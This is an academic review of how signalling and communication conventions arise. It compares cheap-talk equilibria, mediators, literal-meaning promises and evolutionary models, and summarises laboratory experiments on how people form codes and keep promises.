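In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a milder conflict, in which the sender always wants a somewhat higher decision than the receiver does. They showed that the wider this gap, the fewer distinctions the sender can signal in equilibrium, and argued informally that players would reach the most informative equilibrium.

*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (Veller and Hayward, 2015) tested the argument in a simplified game. The state θ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The sender has three signals, which don't affect payoffs, and the receiver picks a decision r from 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The receiver's payoff is −(r − θ)² and the sender's is −(r − θ − γ)², so γ is the gap between their preferred decisions.

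With honest signals, a sender in state 0 gets decision 0 and loses γ². If she pretends that the state is 1, she loses (1 − γ)², so honesty is an equilibrium only when γ is at most 0.5. Suppose instead that senders use one signal for state 0 and another for both higher states, and receivers answer the second signal with decision 1.5. A sender who exaggerates in state 0 now gets 1.5 instead of 1, which is further above what she wants, so this code remains an equilibrium up to a γ of 0.75. Merging the two lower states instead fails when γ is above 0.25, because a sender in state 1 then does better by claiming state 2.

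Veller and Hayward calculated how often senders use each kind of code in the long run, with 100 senders, 100 receivers and very rare mutation. Full honesty dominated when γ was below 0.4, and uninformative signalling dominated when it was above 1. Between those values, partly informative codes dominated, mostly the one that merges the higher states. This broadly supports Crawford and Sobel, but neither boundary matches the value of γ at which the corresponding equilibrium disappears. Between 0.4 and 0.5, honesty is still an equilibrium but no longer the usual outcome. Between 0.75 and 1, partly informative codes dominate although no informative equilibrium exists.

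The payoffs suggest how that can happen. Let γ be 0.9 and suppose senders in every state use the same signal, which receivers answer with 1. The receivers' response to an unused signal can drift to 2, and senders in states 1 and 2 then do better by using it. Once they switch, the old signal reveals state 0, so receivers answer it with 0, and senders in state 0 eventually abandon it too. All senders then pool on the new signal, and the process can repeat. However, Veller and Hayward's frequencies describe only what senders do, so in this range they don't establish how often receivers act on the information.

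### Is a changing population in a stable state?

The long-run distribution can reasonably be called stable. With steady mutation in a finite population, it is unique and doesn't depend on where the population started. After any disturbance, the chance of finding the population in each state returns to its long-run value. Veller and Hayward use the distribution to choose among equilibria, and it can do this where evolutionary stability cannot, as in games whose equilibria are not strict. It also predicts that an observer who sampled many small populations playing the game with high and low states would find more than half of them signalling perfectly, whereas the equilibrium analysis predicts that none would.

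However, at any moment the members of a population follow one particular joint strategy, not the distribution, and a successful mutant will sooner or later replace that strategy. The distribution also gives no signal a meaning, because the two honest codes in that game are mirror images and get equal shares of the time. In the long run, the high state is therefore as likely when A is sent as it is overall. A informs a receiver only if she belongs to a population that currently uses one of the codes.

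The objection is right about joint states. Only the pattern of change is stable here, and calling 57% honesty a stable code would be misleading. But a population can reliably spend most of its time communicating without keeping any one code, and that reliability is what matters to someone who wants to know how often signals inform. Huttegger and Zollman similarly argue that equilibrium analysis is inadequate alone but still worth doing. It is harder to call Wagner's zero-sum game stable in either sense, because without mutation its path depends permanently on where the population began.

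## How do the answers change when the means of communication is fixed in advance?

In the models so far, populations had to build their own codes, and some failed. Other theorists give rational players a working means of communication and ask what they could achieve with it at equilibrium. These theorists differ in how much they assume. Robert Aumann, Françoise Forges and Roger Myerson assume a mediator or device that recommends moves to the players. Joseph Farrell, Matthew Rabin and, in other work, Myerson assume a language whose words already have meanings, although speakers may lie. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, assume only a set of messages, whose meanings come from how the players use them at equilibrium.

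### A mediator who recommends moves

The game of Chicken has the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game. Each player chooses to yield or dare, and wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and earns 14/3 on average, or about 4.67.

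Now suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only the first player dares, or only the second does. He privately tells each player her own move. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, so she earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by yielding. A player who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or dare. She earns 4 on average by obeying and would earn 3.5 by daring. Both therefore obey, and each earns (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average.

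Aumann introduced such arrangements, now known as correlated equilibria, in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, describe his original example, which is this game with a third move that the players never use. In general, let p(a) be the probability that the mediator picks the combination of moves a. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended move aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

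Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the moves a₋ᵢ that the mediator may have recommended to the others. As Forges and Ray explain, a more elaborate device can't produce any outcome that a mediator couldn't produce by recommending moves directly, so these inequalities cover every possible device.

They allow a wide range of outcomes. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, shows that in the best symmetric correlated equilibrium of Chicken, both players yield with probability

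y / (2(z − x) + y),

where x is the payoff when both yield, and y and z are the payoffs to a yielding and a daring player when they meet. With the payoffs above, this probability is ½ and each player earns 5.25. In the worst symmetric correlated equilibrium, both players dare in a fifth of all meetings, and each earns 3.6. The theory gives no reason to expect one of these outcomes over the other.

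A mediator can't help players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. A player told to cooperate does better by defecting, whatever the other player was told, so no correlated equilibrium includes cooperation. By contrast, a small evolving population with many signals may cooperate most of the time.

Players may also have to accept or reject the mediator's plan before they hear his recommendation, and accepting commits them to it. The plans that everyone would accept are called coarse correlated equilibria. In one of Forges and Ray's examples, each player has three moves, and the only correlated equilibrium gives each a payoff of 3, while a coarse one gives each 4. But the two concepts coincide when each player has only two moves, so this commitment doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma either.

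In 1986, Myerson and Forges extended the mediator's role to players with private information. In a communication equilibrium, the players report what they know to the mediator, who recommends moves, and no player gains by lying or disobeying.

Even this doesn't help in the game with high and low states from the previous section, where the sender always wants the receiver to choose high. She would make whichever report led to the recommendation "high" more often, so at equilibrium both reports must lead to it equally often, and the recommendation carries no information. Yet Wagner's small population signals perfectly more than half the time in this game, which is better than any mediator could achieve at equilibrium.

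### Why two players can't talk their way to 5

If two players talk to each other directly, both hear every message. When they stop talking they have the same information, so what they do next must be a Nash equilibrium of Chicken, and talking can only determine which one. Like the pedestrians who disagree about which side to take, they could use a lottery. If the winner dares and the loser yields, each earns only 4.5 on average. No mixture of the Nash equilibria gives both players more than 14/3. The mediator can do better because he leaves each player uncertain about what the other has heard.

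In larger groups, private conversations can replace the mediator. Imre Bárány proved this for four or more players, provided they can sometimes verify what others said earlier, and Dino Gerardi removed that condition for five or more. In two-player games, earlier results relied on extra assumptions, such as that the players can exchange urns or have limited computing power.

Blume shows that imperfect understanding can serve the same purpose. In his example, a physician can speak only in medical terms and a lawyer only in legal ones, and each understands the other with probability 2/3. Neither knows whether the other understands. Each sends one of two words at random, and the pair of words determines who should dare. A player who understands acts on the result, and one who doesn't understand yields. With the payoffs above, each of the three outcomes with non-zero payoffs occurs a third of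 the time, so each player earns 5 on average. A player who doesn't understand expects the other to yield two thirds of the time, so yielding and daring are equally good for that player.

Blume assumes that players never learn each other's language. If selection could act on understanding while everybody kept to these rules, the result would not last. Let a be the share of the population that understands the other's terms, and suppose a is at least 2/3. Those who understand earn 6.5 − 2a on average, and the rest earn 6 − 2a. Understanding would therefore spread to everybody, and the average payoff would fall from 5 to 4.5.

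A conversation with two rounds can reach an average payoff of 5.25. The first player names a random point on a circle, which the second understands only a quarter of the time. If the second player understands, she names a point outside the third of the circle that starts at the first player's point, and then dares. If she doesn't, she names a random point and yields. The first player dares if the second player's point falls inside that third, since she can't have understood, and otherwise yields. Both then yield half the time, and each dares alone a quarter of the time. With similar devices, Blume shows that two players can reach every correlated equilibrium of Chicken.

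### Promises in a language that everyone knows

If words have meanings that everyone knows, a player can simply promise to hunt stag. Aumann used this game to argue that such a promise may convey nothing:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunt hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose Alice and Bob agree to hunt stag, and Alice then wonders whether Bob will do so. If he intends to keep the agreement, he wants her to hunt stag because he earns 9 instead of 0. If he intends to break it, he still wants her to hunt stag because he earns 8 instead of 7. Since he would have agreed in either case, his agreement gives her no information about what he will do. If she is cautious and would have hunted hare without the agreement, she should still hunt hare.

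Game theorists call Bob's promise self-committing, because if Alice believes it, he does best to keep it. But it isn't self-signalling, because he wants her to believe it even if he intends to break it. If hunting hare while the other hunts stag paid 6 instead of 8, the promise would have both properties, because if Bob meant to hunt hare, he would then prefer Alice to hunt hare too.

Theories of literal meaning differ on what should make a promise believable. Demichelis and Weibull compare several in an earlier paper, *Language, Meaning and Games* (2008). In Farrell's theory, listeners believe a speaker unless she could have a strategic reason to mislead them. Myerson requires only that the move the speaker promises and the moves she recommends to others together form a Nash equilibrium, so Bob's promise to hunt stag counts as believable. In Rabin's model, players repeatedly make simultaneous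 proposals and have an agreement once they all propose the same equilibrium.

In *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, Jamison (2012) lets players announce their intended moves for as long as they like. An announcement is credible only if it is close to a best reply to a shared forecast of what the others will do, or to the average of their own credible announcements. If the conversation converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. If the players also avoid ways of talking that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, it leads to an efficient one. But this doesn't answer Aumann's objection, because Jamison's test of credibility requires only that an announcement be self-committing.

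In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that talk can be credible but does not generally lead to efficient equilibria. Even a small conflict can leave room for misunderstanding. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) considers firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and finds that talk helps them coordinate partially but not completely.

For example, suppose two players each earn 2 if they coordinate on their own favourite convention, 1 if they coordinate on the other player's favourite, and nothing otherwise. Without talk, they coordinate 4/9 of the time (about 44%) in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Now suppose each first announces a convention, and they follow the announcements if they match and otherwise play as they would have without talk. Each then announces her favourite with probability 4/5, and they coordinate about 62%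 of the time. Heller and Kuzmics's pedestrians always coordinate because they also use parts of their messages as random digits, which have no literal meaning.

Aumann's argument is about what a message reveals about its sender's intentions. In an evolving population, a message can be informative without anyone intending anything, as long as its senders happen to hunt stag more often than others. This is why a small accidental correlation was enough to help stag-hunting spread in Skyrms's simulations.

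### Messages whose meaning depends on the equilibrium

Crawford and Sobel assume neither a mediator nor a shared language. In the standard example of their theory, the state θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants a decision equal to θ, while the sender wants θ + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one she wants.

Suppose b is 0.1. The sender can't report the exact state honestly, because she would always gain by exaggerating a little. But she can honestly report whether the state is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so she prefers "low" in every lower state and "high" in every higher one.

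In this example, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. When b is 0.1, three intervals would have a total length of more than 1, so the players can use at most two. If b is ¼ or more, the sender can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel prove that every equilibrium divides the states into intervals in this way. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

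The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium players will reach. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them. Some games, such as those in which the players' interests are wholly opposed, have only babbling equilibria. Refinements that rely on unused messages can't rule out babbling, because the sender can choose at random among all the messages, leaving none unused.

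Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed a different test in 2008. An equilibrium passes if the type of sender that no other type wants to imitate does at least as well as it would by revealing itself. In the example, this is the sender in state 0, who wants 0.1 and would get 0 by revealing herself. With two intervals she gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, but with babbling she gets 0.5, which is much further away, so babbling fails the test.

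An evolutionary model doesn't need such a test, because the dynamics determine which equilibria populations reach. In Lewis's game, for example, almost every population moves away from babbling if there are two equally likely states. Whether babbling is plausible therefore depends partly on the rule for how strategies change, and Crawford and Sobel's theory doesn't include one.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) found in *Noisy talk* that a small amount of random error in transmission also improves communication in the standard example, for almost every value of b. The right amount of error gives the players the best payoff any communication device could provide.

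### Can a correlating convention evolve?

Animals have no mediator, but they can base their moves on a difference between them, such as which one owns the territory. If the owner always fights and the intruder always gives way, they avoid damaging fights. Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker analysed this convention in 1976 and noted that the opposite rule, where intruders fight and owners give way, would also work. In 1995, Peter Vanderschraaf extended Lewis's definition of convention to include such correlated equilibria, and Skyrms extended it further to coarse correlated equilibria in *Quasi-Conventions* (2023).

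Ilan Eshel objected in 2005 that a population might as well give priority to whoever has the longest thumb. A model in which ownership is the only available cue can't explain why ownership became the relevant difference. In *Invention and Evolution of Correlated Conventions* (2025), Herrmann and Skyrms therefore let populations invent their own rules. Each individual has an unlimited list of visible traits with random values, and an inventor may introduce a rule such as "play Hawk if my third trait is larger than my opponent's, and otherwise play Dove".

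Two Hawks earn 0 each, two Doves earn 2 each, and a Hawk earns 3 from a Dove, who earns 1. These are the average payoffs when an individual who follows such a rule meets others:

| Opponent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Follows the same rule | 2 |
| Follows a rule based on another trait | 1.5 |
| Follows the opposite rule for the same trait | 1 |
| Hawk or Dove, equally likely | 1.5 |

A population with equal shares of Hawks and Doves earns 1.5 on average. If a share ε adopts one of these rules, its followers earn 1.5 + 0.5ε while the others still earn 1.5. The rule therefore spreads as a secret handshake does. Herrmann and Skyrms show that only a population in which everyone follows the same rule is evolutionarily stable.

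But a single rule rarely took over quickly. In simulations that started with one Hawk and one Dove, one rule made up more than 75% of the population in 5.6% of runs after 100 rounds and in 26.2% after 600, when the simulations became too slow to continue. The first rule invented was the most likely to take over, but 40.6% of the successful rules were invented later. The model has no deaths, so old strategies never disappear, which probably slows these takeovers.

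An evolved convention of this kind can't replace the mediator in Chicken. Both individuals can compare the same traits, so both know who will dare, and they can reach only the one-sided equilibria. With payoffs of 6, 2, 7 and 0, a rule based on a visible trait would still invade the mixed population, because its followers would do as well as residents against residents and better than residents against followers. Yet once everyone had adopted the rule, the average payoff would fall from 4.67 to 4.5. Reaching 5 requires each player to know something the other doesn't, and such private cues can't evolve in Herrmann and Skyrms's model.

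Who interacts with whom can also determine which convention becomes established. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) reports that when social connections change along with behaviour, populations strongly favour the ownership rule that benefits non-owners over the one that benefits owners.

Correlation between partners' types has a different effect. In 1994, Skyrms showed that a dominated strategy such as cooperation can spread if individuals tend to meet their own type. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperators always do better than defectors if more than half of all meetings are reserved for partners of the same type and the rest are random. No mediator could produce this result by recommending moves, because a player who knows her choice doesn't affect her partner's would always defect.

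### A slight dislike of lying

Demichelis and Weibull combine literal meaning with evolution. In their model, players say how they will act before they play a coordination game. The language has a precise message for each move and a message that promises nothing. Players dislike lying, but this affects their choice only between strategies that earn exactly the same payoff. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

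Demichelis and Weibull prove that, with this slight preference, only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable, even in Aumann's game. The new step in their proof shows that some message must go unused. Suppose players used every message, including one that promises nothing. Players who send that message never lie, so everyone else must also be honest, or they would switch to it. Then a player who promised stag would sometimes meet one who promised hare, both would keep their word, and each would have done better to make the other's move. Once a message is unused, drift and a secret handshake can lead to the efficient outcome in the usual way.

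The result allows for lying. In one stable state of Aumann's game, everyone says "hare" and hunts stag, and if a player says "stag", their partner hunts hare. A player who told the truth would lose more from this than they would gain by avoiding a lie. Demichelis and Weibull compare the situation to friends who jokingly agree to meet at a bad restaurant when both know they will go to the good one.

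Communication also doesn't always lead to efficiency when only one player speaks. Suppose one convention gives the speaker 3 and the listener 1, and the other gives the speaker 2 and the listener 6. Only the first is stable, although the second has twice the average payoff. A mutant speaker who would prefer the second convention can't tell whether the listener is also a mutant.

Heller replies that the result comes from treating honesty as a tie-breaker. His counterexample is the inefficient population described earlier, which plays a convention worth 1 when messages match and one worth 2 when they differ, although a third convention is worth 3. Players have four messages, with which they can promise the best, middle or worst move, or promise nothing. This population earns 7/4 if lying carries no penalty.

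Now suppose each lie costs 0.04. The table shows Heller's equilibrium with this cost, rounded to two decimal places.

| Message | Share who send it | Payoff before lying cost | Average lying cost | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing | 27% | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Promises the best move | 23% | 1.77 | 0.04 | 1.73 |
| Promises the middle move | 26% | 1.74 | 0.01 | 1.73 |
| Promises the worst move | 24% | 1.76 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

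Messages that involve more lying become slightly rarer, so people who send them meet fewer others with the same message and end up in the worst convention less often. This exactly offsets the payoff they lose by lying. Heller proves that such a state exists and is evolutionarily stable whenever the loss from lying is small enough.

If honesty is only a tie-breaker, no such adjustment is possible. When all four messages are equally common, they earn the same, so everyone strictly prefers the one that promises nothing. If that message becomes slightly more common than the others, it earns less, and a tie-breaking preference for honesty can't make up the difference. No set of shares can therefore keep all four messages in use. A small continuous cost, however close to zero, still allows all four to remain in use because a slightly higher payoff can always balance it.

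Heller shows that other tie-breakers have the same effect. If one of two messages were slightly harder to pronounce, and this mattered only when payoffs were equal, the players could never use both messages at equilibrium, and again only efficient outcomes would be stable.

Demichelis and Weibull's result is not a reliable guide to evolution, even if the tie-breaker is interpreted as a dislike of lying that affects what people choose but not how many offspring or imitators they have. Heller's example is a Hawk-Dove population in which everyone slightly prefers to play Hawk. An even mixture of Hawks and Doves isn't a Nash equilibrium, since every Dove would rather be a Hawk. But if a few switch, Hawks earn less and selection restores the balance. A population can therefore stay close to a state that the static theory rules out. With small continuous costs of lying, evolution rules out no more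 of the inefficient outcomes when messages have literal meaning than when they are meaningless.

### When the dislike of breaking promises evolves

Demichelis and Weibull assume that everyone dislikes lying to the same slight degree. Heller and Sturrock (2017), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, let the strength of this dislike evolve. Two partners each promise a level of effort between 0 and M, and then choose how much effort to make. If partner i makes effort xᵢ, her material payoff is

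xᵢxⱼ − xᵢ²/(2ρ),

where ρ is less than 1 and effort costs more when ρ is low. If she promised sᵢ, she also feels a psychological loss of ½λᵢ(sᵢ − xᵢ)², where λᵢ is her aversion to breaking promises. This loss affects her choices, but only material payoffs determine which levels of λ spread.

Without this aversion, each partner wants to do only a fraction ρ of what the other does, so both end up doing nothing. A mediator couldn't prevent this. If ρ is 0.9, a partner told to make the greatest effort the mediator ever recommends would prefer to make at most nine tenths of it.

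An intermediate aversion changes this because a high promise then commits its maker to substantial effort, and her partner works harder in response. If both partners have too little aversion, their promises have almost no effect. If they have too much, they do almost exactly what they promised and can't respond to each other afterwards, so each promises less than she expects the other to promise, and again they do nothing.

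For ρ = 0.9, Heller and Sturrock's equations imply that two partners with the same aversion to breaking promises, λ, promise the maximum if λ is between about 0.03 and 6.7. They do about 47% of what they promised if λ is 0.1, 90% if it is 1, and 98% at the top of the range. Selection favours the top of the range because a partner with a stronger aversion can induce the other to work harder, but cooperation collapses if λ is any higher. The evolved partners do slightly less than they promised and earn about 97% of what they would by making the maximum effort.

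This result requires each partner to see how strongly the other dislikes breaking promises. If they never can, someone without this aversion can promise as much as everyone else and then do less, like the mimics who destroy handshakes in the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody makes any effort in equilibrium. Heller and Sturrock show that λ stays at its evolved level if partners nearly always recognise each other's type, and that even a small chance of recognition rules out equilibria without effort. But they assume this recognition is accurate when it occurs, and don't let individuals evolve a false appearance of reliability. The promises also have a fixed meaning, so the model explains why people might keep their word but not how words came to stand for levels of effort.

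### What each account takes as given

The last row of the table gives the evolutionary models of the earlier sections for comparison.

| Account | Given | Selected | Outcomes it allows | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator or device | The device and what each player hears | Nothing; any plan that players would obey | Up to 5.25 each in Chicken; no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Two players who understand each other perfectly can't reach more than 14/3 each by talking |
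| Literal meaning | A shared language | Promises that pass a test of credibility | Often efficient coordination when interests agree | By Aumann's argument, a promise to hunt stag may convey nothing |
| Crawford and Sobel | A set of messages | Nothing; meaning depends on the equilibrium | Reports of intervals, or babbling | Selection often removes babbling, which is always an equilibrium here |
| Correlated conventions | Visible traits | Which trait matters, and who gives way | 4.5 each on average in Chicken | Conventions can spread even if they lower the average payoff |
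| Honesty as a tie-breaker | Meanings and the preference for honesty | Messages and responses | Only efficient coordination | Inefficient states survive if lying has a small continuous cost |
| Evolved promise-keeping | Meanings, and recognition of partners' types | The aversion to breaking promises | High effort, or none if types are hidden | Partners make efforts that no mediator could induce |
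| Evolving signals | A set of messages | Signals and responses together | Efficient codes, partial codes, inefficient conventions or lasting change | Populations can communicate or cooperate in ways that no equilibrium allows |

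## What happens in experiments with people, robots and bacteria?

Many of the theorems describe what happens after unlimited time, or as mutation becomes vanishingly rare. People in a laboratory play for an hour or two, robots evolve for hundreds of generations, and bacteria grow for days. So experiments can show which way signals and responses change, and sometimes that they hold steady for a while, but can rarely show that a population has reached its final state.

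### Codes from meaningless symbols

In 1998, Andreas Blume, Douglas DeJong, Yong-Gwan Kim and Geoffrey Sprinkle had people play Lewis's game with two equally likely states. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe the design in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*. Each group had six senders and six receivers, who kept their roles for 20 rounds and played each round with a random partner. If the receiver chose the right act, both players had a 70% chance of winning a dollar. Otherwise they got nothing.

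The messages were the letters A and B. People might associate A with the first state or with the first act, so the experimenters made the second act correct in the first state. The two associations then favoured opposite codes.

In the first round, pairs succeeded 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The rate rose to 65% in round 5, 74% in round 10, 88% in round 15 and 95% in round 20, when 11 of the 15 groups communicated perfectly. In three more groups, each participant had a private set of labels for the messages, so nobody could use the alphabet as a guide. These groups also started at chance, and all three communicated perfectly in the last round.

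The theory predicts this outcome for two equally likely states, but the rise was slower than it had to be. Everyone could see which states had occurred in earlier rounds and which messages senders had used, so a group could have settled on a code within a few rounds by copying the most common pairing so far. No group was that fast, and until they had a code they communicated only partially, in a way that matches none of the game's equilibria.

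The shared record still helped a great deal, as groups without it were much further from a code by round 20. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues withheld the record throughout but let each group play longer, for 60 rounds. They recruited 240 students, in 20 sessions of 12. After each round, participants learned only the state, signal and act in their own pair.

Bruner and colleagues used symbols such as @ and ! for the states and # and % for the signals, because these have no natural order. The computer also shuffled their positions on the screen. The instructions used "role 1" and "role 2" instead of "sender" and "receiver", but still called the sender's choice a signal. Participants received $7 for turning up, plus $4 for each success and $1 for each failure in two randomly chosen rounds of each game.

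| Game | Groups | At or near a signalling system | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, equally likely | 4 | 4 | |
| Two states, 0.7 and 0.3 | 8 | 7 | One pooled |
| Two states, 0.9 and 0.1 | 8 | 4 | One pooled, two came close to pooling, one fitted no equilibrium |
| Three states, equally likely | 10 | 3 | Seven had no clear code |

By the end of the first game, pairs succeeded about 80% of the time. A few individuals held their groups back. For example, one sender used the same signal in both states, although every receiver was ready to tell the two signals apart.

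### Rare states and third states

Unequal states are predicted to trap some populations in pooling, and more often as the bias grows. The results of the biased games go in that direction. Bruner and colleagues also give the frequencies of signals and responses for some of the groups, so we can check the reason.

When the common state has probability 0.9, receivers should take a signal to mean the rare state only if senders use it more than nine times as often in the rare state as in the common one. In one group, senders always used the second signal in the rare state, but they also used it 18% of the time in the common state, so the ratio was only 5.5. The signal made the rare state more likely, but the common state was still the better guess. Receivers who got this signal guessed the rare state 40% of the time. At these rates, pairs would succeed about 87% of the time, compared with 90%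 if receivers had ignored the signals and always guessed the common state.

Bruner and colleagues describe another group as out of equilibrium because its receivers distinguished the two signals while its senders mostly did not. The frequencies they report imply that these receivers did better by using the signals than they would have by ignoring them, although Bruner and colleagues say the opposite. In the last ten rounds, senders used the first signal only in the rare state, and only a quarter of the time in that state, so receivers who trusted it were always right. Pairs would succeed 92.5% of the time at these rates, and only the senders could have improved. Both groups are weak evidence, however, because six senders together meet the rare state only about six times in ten rounds.

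Another experiment suggests that bias need not prevent communication if one signal is naturally more noticeable. Kris De Jaegher, Stephanie Rosenkranz and Utz Weitzel let senders choose between sending a meaningless message and staying silent, with one state more likely than the other. Fixed pairs played 20 rounds. When sending had a small cost, most plays ended in the efficient code, with silence for the common state and a message for the rare one. Blume, Lai and Lim report that plays also ended in this code when messages were free, though less often. The two codes in Lewis's game are mirror images, but a person who already knows how people use messages and silence doesn't see the two as interchangeable.

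Only three of the ten groups with three states reached a signalling system, a much smaller share than in the replicator simulations, and none ended in partial pooling. The low share is only weak evidence against the theory, because all ten groups did better in the last ten rounds than in the first ten and still seemed to be improving when the experiment ended.

To estimate how long learning might take, Bruner and colleagues simulated 12 urn learners in the same set-up. The learners needed 6,789 rounds on average to reach 95% of the best possible payoff with two equally likely states, and 43,993 rounds with three. People were far quicker, and most participants in the two-state game were following a common code by round 30. The simulated learners took longer with two unequal states than with three equal ones, whereas people found the three-state game harder. Bruner and colleagues suggest that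 people who already use language expect signals to mean something, which helps more when there are few possible codes than when there are many.

Reinhard Selten and Massimo Warglien made the task harder. Their pairs had to agree on strings of letters for geometric figures that varied in shape, insert and colour, over 60 rounds, and senders paid for each letter. Pairs reached a common code in 42% of cases, and in 12% the code was compositional, meaning that each letter stood for one feature of a figure. Pairs did better when they had more letters to use, and when one partner devised the code and the other adjusted to it, instead of both adjusting at once. One partner's strategy then stays nearly fixed while the other's catches up, much as slower receivers helped signalling to evolve in Brusse and Bruner's simulations.

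### When interests diverge

Blume, DeJong and their co-authors also changed the payoffs in their 1998 game so that honest signalling remained an equilibrium but senders preferred pooling. Groups then communicated less. Some still reached a code, but pooling prevailed when the code also had a small basin of attraction. *Information Transmission and Preference Similarity* (Blume, 1996) presents the same pattern as a success for equilibrium theory, because groups tended to end up at an equilibrium whether or not they revealed the state. The comparison between games supports the claim that resistance to mutants is a poor guide to where populations end up.

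*Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, a later experiment by Blume, DeJong and colleagues, had less clear-cut results. It used three states and five acts, again with six senders and six receivers in each group. Every group played 20 rounds of a game in which everybody gained from honesty, then 40 rounds of one of three games with some conflict of interest. In all three, senders in state 3 wanted receivers to distinguish them from the others, while senders in states 1 and 2 had less reason, or none, to want receivers to tell them apart.

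Some groups used meaningless messages. Others used the numbers 1 to 5, which matched the labels on the acts and so worked as recommendations. People communicated in every condition and usually separated state 3 from the other two, as the experimenters had predicted from the partly shared interests. They separated the states more cleanly with numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1997) also reported that without a common language, communication was less likely to evolve and took longer when it did.

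In the game with the most conflict, no equilibrium separates all three states. Blume, Lai and Lim illustrate the conflict between states 1 and 2 with a simpler game, in which the two states are equally likely. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Safe act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| State 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Suppose one message revealed state 1 and another revealed state 2. Receivers would respond to the first with act 1 and to the second with act 2, so senders in state 2 would earn 1 instead of −1 by sending the first message. In every equilibrium, receivers therefore take the safe act whatever message they receive.

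In the groups with numbered messages, senders in state 1 got their favourite act every time in the last five rounds, although that act is not part of any equilibrium. Senders in state 2 often imitated them, but others asked for their own favourite act and so revealed their state. With the payoffs in the table, a receiver should keep trusting a request for act 1 as long as fewer than half of the senders in state 2 imitate it. But each sender who revealed state 2 would have gained by imitating, so this pattern should not last under a process that favours higher payoffs, yet it was still there after 40 rounds. Some receivers also kept following recommendations that revealed a state in which another act would have given them a higher payoff, which Blume and colleagues call "sucker behavior".

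Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2015), in *Communication Without the Cooperative Principle*, tested whether signalling costs too low for full honesty lead to a hybrid equilibrium, and found that participants learned to communicate partially. The published version, *Communication without common interest* (2020), reaches the same conclusion. This supports the claim that partial honesty can develop through learning, but it doesn't establish that the groups' behaviour had settled or that it would show the lasting cycles found in Wagner's model.

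*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* points out that Rubin and colleagues compared the hybrid game with one in which interests were aligned, so they couldn't separate the effect of a signal's cost from the effect of the trade-off between its cost and its benefit to the sender. The later paper reports an experiment designed to separate the two, and concludes that condition-dependent trade-offs keep signals honest. This agrees with the theoretical result that honesty depends on what a cheat would lose, regardless of the cost to an honest sender.

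### Promises in ordinary language

In other experiments, people tell each other in plain words what they intend to do. These experiments can test whether listeners believe promises and whether speakers keep them, but not how the words got their meaning, because the participants already know the language.

In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) tested Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt stag may convey nothing. The 162 participants played ten rounds in groups of six, with a new random partner each round. In the main treatment, one player in each pair marked a form that read "I intend to play" A or B before both chose their moves. Each player earned 90 if both chose B and 70 if both chose A. If they chose differently, the player who chose A earned 80 and the player who chose B earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game.

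Without messages, people chose B 35% of the time, and both players did so in only 19% of pairs. With messages, senders promised B in 315 of 330 cases. They kept the promise 94% of the time, and receivers chose B just as often after hearing it. Both players chose B in 86% of all pairs, so Aumann's argument did not correctly predict how these students would behave.

But when the sender had to choose her move before writing the message, both players chose B only 46% of the time after a promise of B, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that the order might matter in this way. If the move is already fixed, a listener can easily see that the sender would write "B" whichever move she had chosen. Results varied widely between groups in this treatment, so some groups seem to have trusted the messages while others did not.

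Making B riskier did not clearly change how often both players chose it. In the safest version, choosing B is worthwhile only if the partner does so with a probability above 2/3, and both players chose B in 84% of pairs. In the riskiest version, the probability must be above 7/8, and both chose B in 86% of pairs. Charness contrasts this with Blume's prediction that messages work less well as the efficient move becomes riskier. But that prediction is strongest for messages without prior meaning, and Charness's messages were complete sentences.

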